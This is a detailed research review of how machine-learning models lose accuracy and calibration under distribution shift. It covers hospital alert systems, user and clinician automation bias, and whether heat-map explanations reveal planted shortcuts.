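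In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, on satellite and aerial photographs. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a simple classifier on top of each. Average accuracy fell from 84% to 34% at the third of five levels of simulated cloud, and to 15% at the fifth. Almost every model became overconfident. For encoders trained on satellite or aerial images, temperature scaling did not reduce the average calibration error at the third level, which was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. A Gaussian process, a type of classifier with a built-in estimate of its own uncertainty, roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

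Ensembles helped only partly in this study, and for one encoder they made calibration worse under the heaviest cloud. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier results, because all five members of each ensemble used the same encoder and so could disagree only in the final step. Ovadia and colleagues had found that methods that add randomness only to a network's last layer did poorly under shift. The clouds were also artificial, and unlike Roschewitz and colleagues, Lehmann and colleagues did not test encoders retrained for the task.

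The ranking of the 16 encoders by calibration on clear images had almost no relation to their ranking under cloud at the third level (a rank correlation of 0.07). A standard calibration test would therefore have been almost no help to a buyer in choosing an encoder that would stay calibrated under cloud.

Modern methods can therefore considerably reduce overconfidence under shift, but none has been shown to eliminate it. How much remains depends on the shift, which nobody has seen yet.

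### Errors that never reach a reviewer

Many organisations want a model to handle the easy cases and pass the rest to a person. This is called selective prediction, and it usually relies on the model's confidence score to pick the cases.

Suppose that a model makes 1,000 predictions and a clinician reviews the 100 with the lowest confidence. Before a shift, the model is right about 95% of the other 900 and 60% of the reviewed ones. After the shift, these figures fall to 70% and 55%, while the confidence values stay about the same:

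| | Errors among 900 unreviewed cases | Errors among 100 reviewed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 45 | 40 |
| After the shift | 270 | 45 |

Total errors have nearly quadrupled, from 85 to 315, but the clinician finds only five more than before. She has the same workload and sees roughly the same kind of mistakes. If the hospital judges the model by her corrections, it will conclude that little has changed.

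Lehmann and colleagues similarly found that, on clear images, discarding the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on the rest. As corruption increased, this gain shrank to about zero, and for a few encoders it became slightly negative, meaning the discarded predictions were more accurate than those kept. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis on selective prediction, also reports that low confidence became a worse guide to which inputs were hard as shifts grew stronger.

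Low confidence can still be a useful reason to check a case. But an organisation that checks only low-confidence cases cannot count its confident errors, so it would also need to review some confident predictions.

### Four hospital systems after deployment

Unlike hospitals, researchers who run a benchmark create the shift themselves and have all the correct answers. The four systems that Kopanitsa followed for 18 to 24 months show what a decline looks like in routine use. Nobody changed the models, their input definitions or their alert thresholds during that time.

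| System | Task | Predictions | Usual delay of the outcome label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Risk that an inpatient will need intensive care within 24 hours | 1,240,000 | 1–3 days |
| B | Sepsis risk in the emergency department and on wards | 410,000 | 3–14 days |
| C | Diagnostic support in specialty outpatient clinics | 96,000 | 2–8 weeks |
| D | Risk of an adverse outcome within 30 days, from CT and MR scans | 68,000 | 7–30 days |

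Kopanitsa compared performance before deployment with the first six months of use and with the period after that:

| System | Measure | Validation | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | AUROC | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| A | Calibration slope | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| A | Calibration intercept | 0.02 | −0.18 | −0.36 |
| B | AUROC | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| B | Calibration slope | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
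| B | Calibration intercept | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.41 |
| C | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| C | Calibration slope | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| C | Calibration intercept | −0.01 | −0.09 | −0.17 |
| D | AUROC | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| D | Calibration slope | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| D | Calibration intercept | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.19 |

In Systems A and B, calibration got worse before ranking did. During System A's first six months, the fall in AUROC was within the margin of error, while the 95% confidence interval for the calibration slope moved from 0.97–1.05 to 0.82–0.94. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would have seen nothing wrong. If the slope and intercept come from one regression, then in System A's later period the actual risk was about 65% when the system displayed 80%, and about 8% when it displayed 5%. A displayed 20% was still roughly right, so the harm would depend on where the hospital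 had set its alert threshold.

Kopanitsa presents early loss of calibration as a general pattern, but most of the evidence comes from these two systems. System D lost the most ranking ability, 0.07 in total, including 0.03 in the first six months. Its calibration slope fell less than System A's or B's, so a monitor that tracked only the slope would have understated System D's decline.

Effective treatment can make correct alerts look false by preventing the predicted outcome, so part of the apparent loss of calibration might even reflect success. This would push the slope below 1 and the intercept below 0, as happened here. An alert can also make itself look correct by prompting a transfer or diagnosis that would not otherwise have occurred. Kopanitsa acknowledges such feedback but did not model it.

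Delays in the outcome labels limit how soon anyone could have noticed that the model was failing. For System C, one month's predictions may not all have confirmed diagnoses until two months later, and the hospital then needs enough confirmed diagnoses to tell a real decline from chance.

The model's inputs changed sooner. Kopanitsa related each system's calibration slope over time to several possible warning signs, using standardised coefficients, which put them all on the same scale. A negative coefficient means that calibration was worse when the sign was stronger:

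| Sign | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Late data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Change in which inputs were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Change in patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Alert acknowledgements and overrides | −0.07 | −0.06 | – | – |

In Systems A and B, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and unfinished staff notes. These gaps appeared before or at the same time as the loss of calibration. A missing value differs from the distortions in most benchmarks because it leaves the input with less information about the answer, as *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) points out about removed evidence. Ideally the prediction would become less certain, but many models receive a default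 value in place of the missing one and return a risk in the usual form.

These associations don't prove that missing data caused the decline, because any two quantities that change steadily over the same months will be correlated. Kopanitsa's pooled analysis included a term for time, which only partly addresses this. The study also has a single author and covers one organisation, and the size of the decline may be very different elsewhere. Because the systems are anonymous, outsiders can't check the results against other information about them.

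The last row of the table covers systems A and B, where records of how staff acknowledged or overrode alerts showed no clear relationship with the loss of calibration. Both coefficients were close to zero, and their confidence intervals included zero (−0.16 to 0.02 for A and −0.15 to 0.03 for B). A manager watching the override rate would probably have missed the decline. Staff may still have noticed it, but Kopanitsa did not measure their trust in the systems or how far they relied on them. A nurse who had stopped believing the alerts might have gone on acknowledging them as before.

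## Why users do not notice the decline

A nurse using a failing alert model has information the model lacks. She can see the patient, remembers earlier alerts, and sometimes hears how a case turned out. In principle, she could notice that the alerts have become less reliable.

A clinician is unlikely to notice that a model has become less accurate. She rarely learns the outcomes, and she sees too few cases to tell a decline from bad luck. She therefore judges the model by other cues, such as how often it agrees with her, and these may not change when its accuracy does. She also can't tell which patients are unlike those in the training data.

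Most of the experiments on these obstacles used lay people recruited online. Studies of radiologists and physicians have mainly tested the narrower question of whether professionals follow a particular piece of wrong advice.

### Outcomes that never reach the user

Some outcomes never appear, such as whether a lender's rejected applicants would have repaid. Others appear only after a long delay, as in college admissions and long-term investment (Lu and Yin, 2021, *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*).

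A nurse may remember a false alarm but never hear about a patient without an alert who falls ill two days later on another ward. Suppose that a shift reduces the alert model's sensitivity from 80% to 60%, and that everything else stays as in the original example, where 1,000 of 10,000 patients fall seriously ill:

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 800 | 600 |
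| False alerts | 900 | 900 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 40% |
| Ill patients without an alert | 200 | 400 |

The number of missed patients has doubled, but a nurse who judges the model by its alerts sees only a small change. Following up patients without an alert wouldn't help her much either. If she checked 20 of them, she would expect to find about one who had fallen ill, compared with about one in 40 before the shift.

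### How many cases it takes

Now suppose that the nurse learns every outcome. She knows that the model's error rate has been 10% for years, and a shift then raises it to 15%. She sees 20 cases a week, so the average rises from two errors a week to three. About 32% of weeks had three or more errors by chance at the old rate, and about 40% have two or fewer at the new one. A single bad week is therefore weak evidence that the model has become less accurate.

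A standard formula gives the number of cases she needs. With $e_0$ for the old error rate and $e_1$ for the new one,

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{e_0(1-e_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)}}{e_1-e_0}\right)^2$$

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% (a one-sided test), and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 10% to 15%, the top of the fraction is 0.794 and the bottom is 0.05, so she needs 253 cases, or 13 weeks. She would conclude that the model had got worse if she counted 34 or more errors in those cases. At the old rate, she would expect about 25.

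The time depends heavily on the size of the rise:

| Error rate rises from 10% to | Cases with known outcomes | Weeks at 20 cases a week |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1,471 | 74 |
| 15% | 253 | 13 |
| 20% | 69 | 4 |
| 30% | 20 | 1 |

A careful user could therefore detect a collapse within a week or two but miss a small decline for more than a year.

In practice, detecting the decline would take longer. If she learned only a quarter of the outcomes, she would need 51 weeks to collect 253 of them. She would also rarely know the old error rate exactly. If she had to estimate it from her own cases, she would need about 540 from before the shift and another 540 from after it, and the second group would take 27 weeks to collect. These figures also assume that she keeps a written count, since few people could remember whether they had seen 25 errors or 38 in three months.

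Small case numbers are a much bigger problem for individual users than for the organisation. Thirteen nurses with the same caseload would together see 260 cases in a week, enough for the hospital to detect the same rise if it collected their outcomes.

### What people go by instead

People form an opinion of a model even when they don't know how many errors it makes. They base it partly on the accuracy its developers claim.

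*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments with lay people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first, 1,994 people predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events had wanted to see their dates again. For each of 40 events, they made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and could then change their answer. The researchers told some of them that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and told the rest nothing about its accuracy. Every group saw the same predictions, but people who had been told 90% or 95% followed them more often.

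After 20 events, a screen showed each person their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80% in every group. Before people saw this screen, the model's claimed accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in how often they switched to its answer after first disagreeing with it. Afterwards, the claimed accuracy explained 1.4%.

The results for the 90% and 95% groups are more worrying for anyone who relies on users to notice a shift. These people learned that the model had done worse than the researchers had told them, yet they agreed with it more often afterwards, as did every other group. Only 68 of the 1,994 had been at least as accurate as the model, so nearly everyone saw on the screen that the model had done better than they had. An exploratory analysis by Yin and colleagues suggests that people compare the model's record with their own rather than with the accuracy they were promised.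 That is a sensible way to decide whose answer to use, but it won't reveal a decline as long as the model remains better than its user.

The participants in the 90% group also had little statistical reason to be suspicious. A model that is 90% accurate gets 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time. For a 95% accurate model, the chance is under 2%.

Larger gaps did have an effect. In the second experiment, with 757 people, some saw on screen that the model had been right only 55% of the time. For them, a claimed accuracy of 60% or 90% then made no significant difference. In the third, with 1,042 people, the model's accuracy on the first 20 events was 55%, 80% or 100%, and everyone then saw the same predictions for the next 20. People followed the model more if its record was better, whether the claimed accuracy was 50% or 90%.

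Lay people respond to a model's accuracy when someone counts the errors and shows them the result. The experiments don't show that people would notice a decline without seeing that result, and Yin and colleagues left open how long noticing would take. They also warn that a few cases are a poor guide to accuracy. After 16 right answers out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true accuracy runs from about 58% to 92%.

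Lu and Yin used the same speed-dating task but removed the screen. Their first experiment had 301 lay participants and began with 20 events that people in a pilot study had answered confidently. The majority in the pilot had been right about 14 events and wrong about six. The researchers made three models, each right about 14 of the 20. One agreed with the majority on all 20 events, one on 14 and one on eight. Participants received no feedback. They then predicted ten harder events, for which all three models gave the same answers.

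People relied most on the model that had agreed with them most. The difference in switching between the highest and lowest levels of agreement was about half a standard deviation. More agreement in the first part also made people more likely to end up with the model's answer when that answer was wrong. People also believed that a model was more accurate when it had agreed with them more, although all three models were equally accurate. The model that agreed with people least could have corrected the most mistakes, because it had been right about all six events on which most people were confidently wrong.

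Agreement isn't a useless cue. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that the user is right with probability $h$ and the model with probability $a$, and that their errors are independent. They then agree with probability

$$ha + (1-h)(1-a)$$

If a user is right 80% of the time, a fall in the model's accuracy from 90% to 85% reduces how often she agrees with it from 74% to 71%. She can observe her rate of agreement without learning any outcomes. But by the formula for detecting a change in a rate, she would need about 1,353 cases, or 68 weeks, to detect the fall. That is more than five times as many cases as she would need if she knew the outcomes. A user who can only guess will agree with the model half the time, whatever its accuracy. And if a shift misleads the user and the model in the same way, for instance because a new group of patients shows milder signs, agreement may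 stay high while both get worse.

People seem to judge a model by how often it agrees with them mainly when they have nothing better to go on. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 events that their model had been right either 50% or 80% of the time. Their reliance on the model then depended on that figure, and the earlier level of agreement had no significant effect of its own.

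A third experiment had 402 participants. Lu and Yin analysed 308 of them, excluding the rest to make the level of agreement similar across groups. People relied less on a model that had contradicted them when they were confident than on one that had contradicted them when they were unsure, but only if they had also been confident in the cases where it agreed with them. Lu and Yin suggest that people watch for obvious mistakes. If so, errors on cases the user finds difficult, where she most needs the model's help, will do less to change her opinion of it.

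More information about a model does not necessarily make people more critical of it. *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) found that four types of information about a system all increased people's trust in its recommendations.

### Practice in finding errors

Training might help users who misjudge a model. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tested a debugging exercise with 234 lay people recruited online through Prolific. The participants decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or came from people who had never stayed at the hotel. An AI system gave an answer for each review and highlighted the ten words that had influenced it most. Nobody told the participants how accurate the system was.

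Everyone judged ten reviews before the exercise and ten after it, and the AI was right about eight in each set. The exercise used eight other reviews, and the AI was wrong about four of them. Three groups checked the AI's answers, corrected its highlights, and then saw what they had missed. Each of these groups saw the good and bad examples in a different order. A fourth group judged the eight reviews in the ordinary way, without feedback.

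The exercise did not improve people's estimates of the AI's accuracy. Across all four groups, the average participant thought both before and after the exercise that the AI had been right about 5.8 of the ten reviews, when the true number was eight. Such an underestimate would hide a decline just as well as blind trust, because if the AI's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 58%, it would only have matched what participants already believed.

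Among participants who did the exercise, accuracy fell significantly, from 67% to 63%. They also adopted the AI's answer in 28% of disagreements, down from 34%, but this change was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early left a bad impression. The AI got half of the exercise wrong by design, so anyone who became more sceptical reasoned sensibly from an unrepresentative sample. But the evidence that the exercise did harm is weak, because the changes did not differ significantly among the four groups, including the one that skipped the exercise. Participants also spent an average of 51 minutes on the study, so tiredness may explain some of the fall.

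### Inputs that look ordinary to the user

A user who doesn't see outcomes usually can't recognise the cases that the model is likely to get wrong either, because she has never seen the training data and can't tell which cases differ from it. A judge would find nothing unusual about a 22-year-old defendant, even if the training data contained nobody under 25.

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested whether people behave differently on such cases. They expected that people would be better at spotting a model's mistakes when the case was unlike its training data. They used three tasks, each with 1,296 lay participants from Mechanical Turk:

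- In ICPSR, named after the data archive, participants predicted whether a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or miss a court date. The model's training data included only defendants aged 25 or over.
- In COMPAS, named after a risk-assessment tool used in American courts, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The training data included only those aged 26 or over.
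- In BIOS, they read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from five options. The training data included only biographies of at least 281 characters.

Each participant judged ten cases of the kind in the training data and ten of the excluded kind. The researchers had chosen the age and length limits to make the model's accuracy fall as far as possible. The table gives the accuracy of the model and of people who worked without its help:

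| Task | Model, familiar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases | People alone, familiar cases | People alone, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| COMPAS | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| BIOS | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

The two recidivism tasks provide the main evidence that users do react to unfamiliar cases. People agreed with the model about ten percentage points less often on young defendants than on older ones. They also agreed less often with its wrong predictions. This held in all six versions of the ICPSR experiment, which differed in the help participants received, and in three of the six COMPAS versions. Liu and colleagues conclude that people may be better at correcting the model's mistakes on unfamiliar cases.

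The details make this result less encouraging. In three of the six versions, participants never saw the model's predictions for the cases they were judging, so "agreement" meant only that they and the model had reached the same answer separately. Agreement with wrong predictions fell in these versions too. People who hadn't seen a prediction can't have noticed that it was bad, so at least part of the fall must have another cause. The simplest explanation is that people's own ideas about young defendants differed from the pattern the model had learned from older ones. In COMPAS, the fall was significant in only one of the three versions that showed the predictions. In ICPSR, people also agreed less with the model's correct predictions for young defendants in five of the six versions.

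Showing people the model's predictions made them more likely to make the same mistakes as the model. For young defendants in ICPSR, people in all three versions that displayed predictions agreed with wrong predictions significantly more often than people who received no help.

For professions, by contrast, people agreed with the model slightly more on the short biographies, although it was less accurate on them. The difference was usually within two percentage points and was significant in only one version. It came mostly from more agreement with correct predictions. When the model was wrong, agreement did not differ significantly between short and long biographies in five of the six versions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the short texts left people unsure, so they turned to the model. If so, missing information can make people rely on a model just when it also has less information.

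People who had the model's help did worse than the model alone on familiar cases in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases the gap was smaller, but they still did significantly worse for professions and never did significantly better. Even in ICPSR, where the model was right about only 55% of young defendants and guessing would give 50%, whatever people noticed about these cases wasn't enough for them to do significantly better than the model.

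Some versions of the experiment included interactive explanations. Participants could change a defendant's age or criminal record, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. They could also see how much weight the model gave each feature. Static explanations only coloured the important features. In both recidivism tasks, people with interactive explanations were more likely to call the model's help useful than people with static ones. But their decisions were no more accurate, and they followed wrong predictions just as often. In ICPSR, people with the most interactive version agreed with wrong predictions most often, though not significantly more often than people with the static version.

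A possible reason is that the interactive tools encouraged people to test ideas they already held. In a survey at the end, participants named the three features that had most influenced their decisions. Those who had used the tools were more likely to name age and type of offence in ICPSR, and race and sex in COMPAS. In ICPSR, they were less likely to name the features most closely related to the outcome, such as earlier failures to appear in court. In a pilot study with 15 participants, people also tended to reject predictions whose explanations contradicted their intuitions. One objected that the model linked violent offences to compliance with the terms of release. The data did contain this pattern, so the objection was a poor reason to distrust the model.

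Liu and colleagues did not mark the unfamiliar cases for participants, but they recommend that future tools show how similar a case is to the training data. In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) studied reliance under covariate shift in people who, according to Liu and colleagues, knew about the shift. Nurses and loan officers seldom know, because someone would first have to detect the shift and tell them.

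### Automation bias among professionals

Clinicians know far more about their cases than online participants know about defendants or strangers' dates, and some nurses have noticed that a model was failing. But expertise gives only partial protection. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard contradictory information. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In a commission error, a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a nurse treats a healthy patient because of a false alert. In an omission error, a clinician fails to act because the system did not prompt her, as when a nurse overlooks a deteriorating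 patient because there was no alert.

*Augmentation or erosion?* singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the effect. In it, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. In fact, the researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. All of the first ten were correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

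| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The design resembles a sudden shift, because the system's accuracy fell from 100% to 70% after the first ten cases. When the suggestion was wrong, even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to practice, because the study measured reactions to supposed AI advice rather than to a tool in real use.

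Other studies of professionals have found similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct advice made an accurate decision much more likely, but wrong advice made participants significantly less accurate than having no advice. The review also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when advice is hard to check. A risk score for the next 30 days is very hard to check, because the event it predicts hasn't happened yet.

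*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a recent randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when they used a language model as a diagnostic assistant. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study in which physicians received a model's suggestions while still questioning the patient, also reports signs of over-reliance. But physicians do not always accept a model's suggestions. The same paper describes an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 performed well on its own.

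Accepting individual wrong predictions makes it harder to notice that they have become more common, because the nurse has no disagreement to remember and the hospital can't count an override. Suppose a nurse overrides 20% of the model's wrong predictions and 5% of its correct ones. If the model's error rate rises from 10% to 15%, her override rate rises from 6.5% to 7.25%. At 20 cases a week, that is one extra override about every seven weeks. Such a weak response could help explain why overrides had no clear relationship with the loss of calibration in two of the hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed.

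## Whether explanations help users see a shift

Many medical models come with an explanation of each prediction, partly so that users can catch mistakes. The hope is that when an explanation shows that features unrelated to the patient's illness drove a prediction, the user will notice and discount it. *Ensembled deep learning model outperforms human experts in diagnosing biliary atresia*, a study of gallbladder ultrasound, makes the typical argument that a model may be relying on the wrong features if the area it focuses on misses every region that experts use.

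For an explanation to help, it has to reveal the bad feature, and the user has to read it, understand it and act on it. Experiments have found problems at every step.

### Feature attributions and heat maps

A feature attribution divides a prediction among the model's inputs. The simplest case is a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the inputs are independent of one another, input $i$ contributes

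$$a_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

where $a_i$ is its weight, $x_i$ is the patient's value and $\mu_i$ is the average in the training data. Suppose that an alert model has three inputs, and that the laboratory then switches creatinine to a unit that makes its values 88 times as high:

| Input | Weight | Training average | Patient's value | Contribution | Contribution after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
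| Heart rate | 0.04 | 80 | 105 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Creatinine | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 52.3 |
| Age | 0.02 | 60 | 70 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | | 1.3 | 53.5 |

Before the switch, a fast heart rate accounts for most of the patient's raised score. Afterwards, creatinine accounts for nearly all of it. A nurse who knows that the patient's kidneys are healthy can see from the attribution why she should ignore the alert.

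For more complicated models, developers often use Shapley values, which come from game theory. Imagine revealing a patient's inputs to the model one at a time and noting how much the expected prediction changes when input $j$ appears. The Shapley value $S_j$ is the average of that change over all possible orders. The contributions always add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one:

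$$\sum_j S_j(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

A heat map is an attribution for an image. One method, the input gradient, colours each pixel by how much the score for an answer would change if that pixel changed slightly. Other methods colour whole regions.

An attribution cannot reveal a pure concept shift, because it depends on the model, the patient's inputs and the training data, and a new definition of sepsis changes none of these. A patient's attribution would also stay the same if sepsis became rarer. At best, explanations of this kind can expose shortcuts, recording errors and unfamiliar inputs.

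### Planted shortcuts

Explanations have helped researchers find real shortcuts. In one demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues showed that an image classifier identified wolves by the snow behind them. DeGrave and colleagues found that models for detecting COVID-19 relied on side markers, annotations and image borders. According to *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*, DeGrave's group recommended making explanations a precondition for clinical use.

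In such successes, the researchers often knew or suspected what they were looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when nobody does. They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of children's hands, grade arthritis from X-rays of knees, and identify dog breeds. In the training data, they added an artificial signal to the images of one class. For example, they added a hospital tag reading "MGH" to the hand X-rays in the pre-puberty category. For other networks, the signal was vertical stripes or a blurred background.

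To confirm that a network relied on the signal, the researchers added it to images the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as relying on the signal if this moved more than 85% of the images into the planted class. For a normal network, the figure had to be below 10%.

They then produced heat maps with four methods and compared them using a measure of visual similarity. By their rule of thumb, 0.2–0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The table gives the range across the four methods for the bone-age networks:

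| Comparison | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Images with the signal: the network's map and an ideal map that marks only the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Images without the signal: maps from a network that relies on it and from a normal network | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |

A developer who suspects the tag and looks at a tagged image will probably see the heat map highlight it. Blur is much harder to find, even for someone looking for it, because a heat map shows which regions affected the model's output, but not which property of those regions mattered. The same problem would arise with the pneumonia X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied. Most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital, so a network could rely on the hospital's identity while its heat map highlighted the lungs.

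The second row simulates a developer who suspects nothing and looks at ordinary images. Higher values mean that the maps give her fewer clues. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reliably reveal the problem. Three of the four methods did score below 0.4 for the tag, so the maps from the two networks differed. But two normal networks with different starting weights might also produce different maps, so it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from the tag. In practice, a developer also has only one network and no normal version to compare it with.

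Heat maps also gave false alarms. On tagged images, maps from normal networks had a similarity of 0.46–0.61 to the ideal map of the tag, even though the tag rarely changed those networks' predictions. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the network uses a shortcut.

The study included two other kinds of explanation. In concept activation, a developer collects examples of a concept, such as hospital tags, and measures how sensitive a class's score is to that concept. This method detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, the results for normal and defective networks did not differ significantly. The second method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It ranked tagged images at the top, but a developer would first have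 to choose a tagged image to explain.

Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible false signals. The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
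|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept activation rejected the defective model. People with heat maps gave it a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for the normal model, so the explanations seem to have made them somewhat more doubtful. That is a little better than the paper's summary, which calls every method ineffective without a warning. Influential training images didn't help people tell the models apart, since both got a 3. A rating of 3 is also a weak sign of doubt about a model with a planted defect, and the participants were judging reliability, unlike a nurse treating a patient.

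### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that the explanations contain more information than Adebayo and colleagues' measures suggest. To show that these measures are hard to interpret, they scored two artificial heat maps, one that marked a planted stripe perfectly and one that was pure noise. On the measure for known signals, the perfect map scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965.

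Their alternative is to train a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model being explained relies on a planted signal. For each signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The images were simple computer-generated shapes from two datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes, and the signals were a small square, a stripe and random noise.

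| Explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

The classifier could detect the defect from the 3dshapes heat maps even when the images did not contain the signal and belonged to other classes. It was right at least 98% of the time on these images, but Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the maps that would reveal the defect to a person.

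This is strong evidence that explanations contain information about shortcuts, but weaker evidence that they can reveal unknown ones. The classifier had learned from 70 models with exactly the defect it was looking for. A hospital that has bought one model and doesn't know what its shortcut might be can't train such a classifier. The main experiments also involved no human participants, so the paper gives no reason to be more optimistic than Adebayo and colleagues about whether a person can find an unexpected shortcut by looking at explanations.

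### Explanations of unfamiliar inputs

A shift can also affect the explanations. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, studied photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at four locations. When they tested an ordinary network on a location left out of its training, a standard measure of heat-map quality fell from 0.778 to 0.584 on average. Some maps highlighted tree branches as well as the animal, even when the network had named the animal correctly.

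If the network was using the branches, those maps were accurate, and a user would have good reason to worry about the model. But it would be a mistake to reject those predictions, so an odd explanation is an imperfect guide to which predictions are wrong.

A normal-looking explanation can also be misleading. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, experts reported trusting the model more in 86.7% of evaluations after seeing its heat maps. The paper points out that a map can agree with expert reasoning without faithfully showing how the network reached its answer. The maps also did poorly with staining artefacts. Staining differs between laboratories, so moving the model to a new laboratory might make the maps worse just when users need them.

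### Whether users read them

An explanation can't help a user who doesn't read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analyzes predictions by 283 people recruited online about which university students would drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a prediction, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and predicted again. One case's explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who saw that case didn't follow it. Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases.

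The 87% probably overstates the problem. The researchers had put the instruction in the easiest case, where every participant had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed. They later decided they had hidden it too well. Participants also improved from 65.5% to 72.3% with the AI's help, and the quick ones were no less accurate than the slow ones.

A more useful finding is that, after allowing for other factors, people spent about 46% less time on their final decision when the AI agreed with their first choice. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it means users give explanations the least attention when they have made the same mistake as the model.

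### Clinicians and biased models

In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians who see an explanation discount bad predictions. The study followed a call by the US Food and Drug Administration for developers to make the logic of their models transparent or explainable so that clinicians could review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

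The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read vignettes of real patients with acute respiratory failure, each including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. Accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments, according to The Hospitalist.

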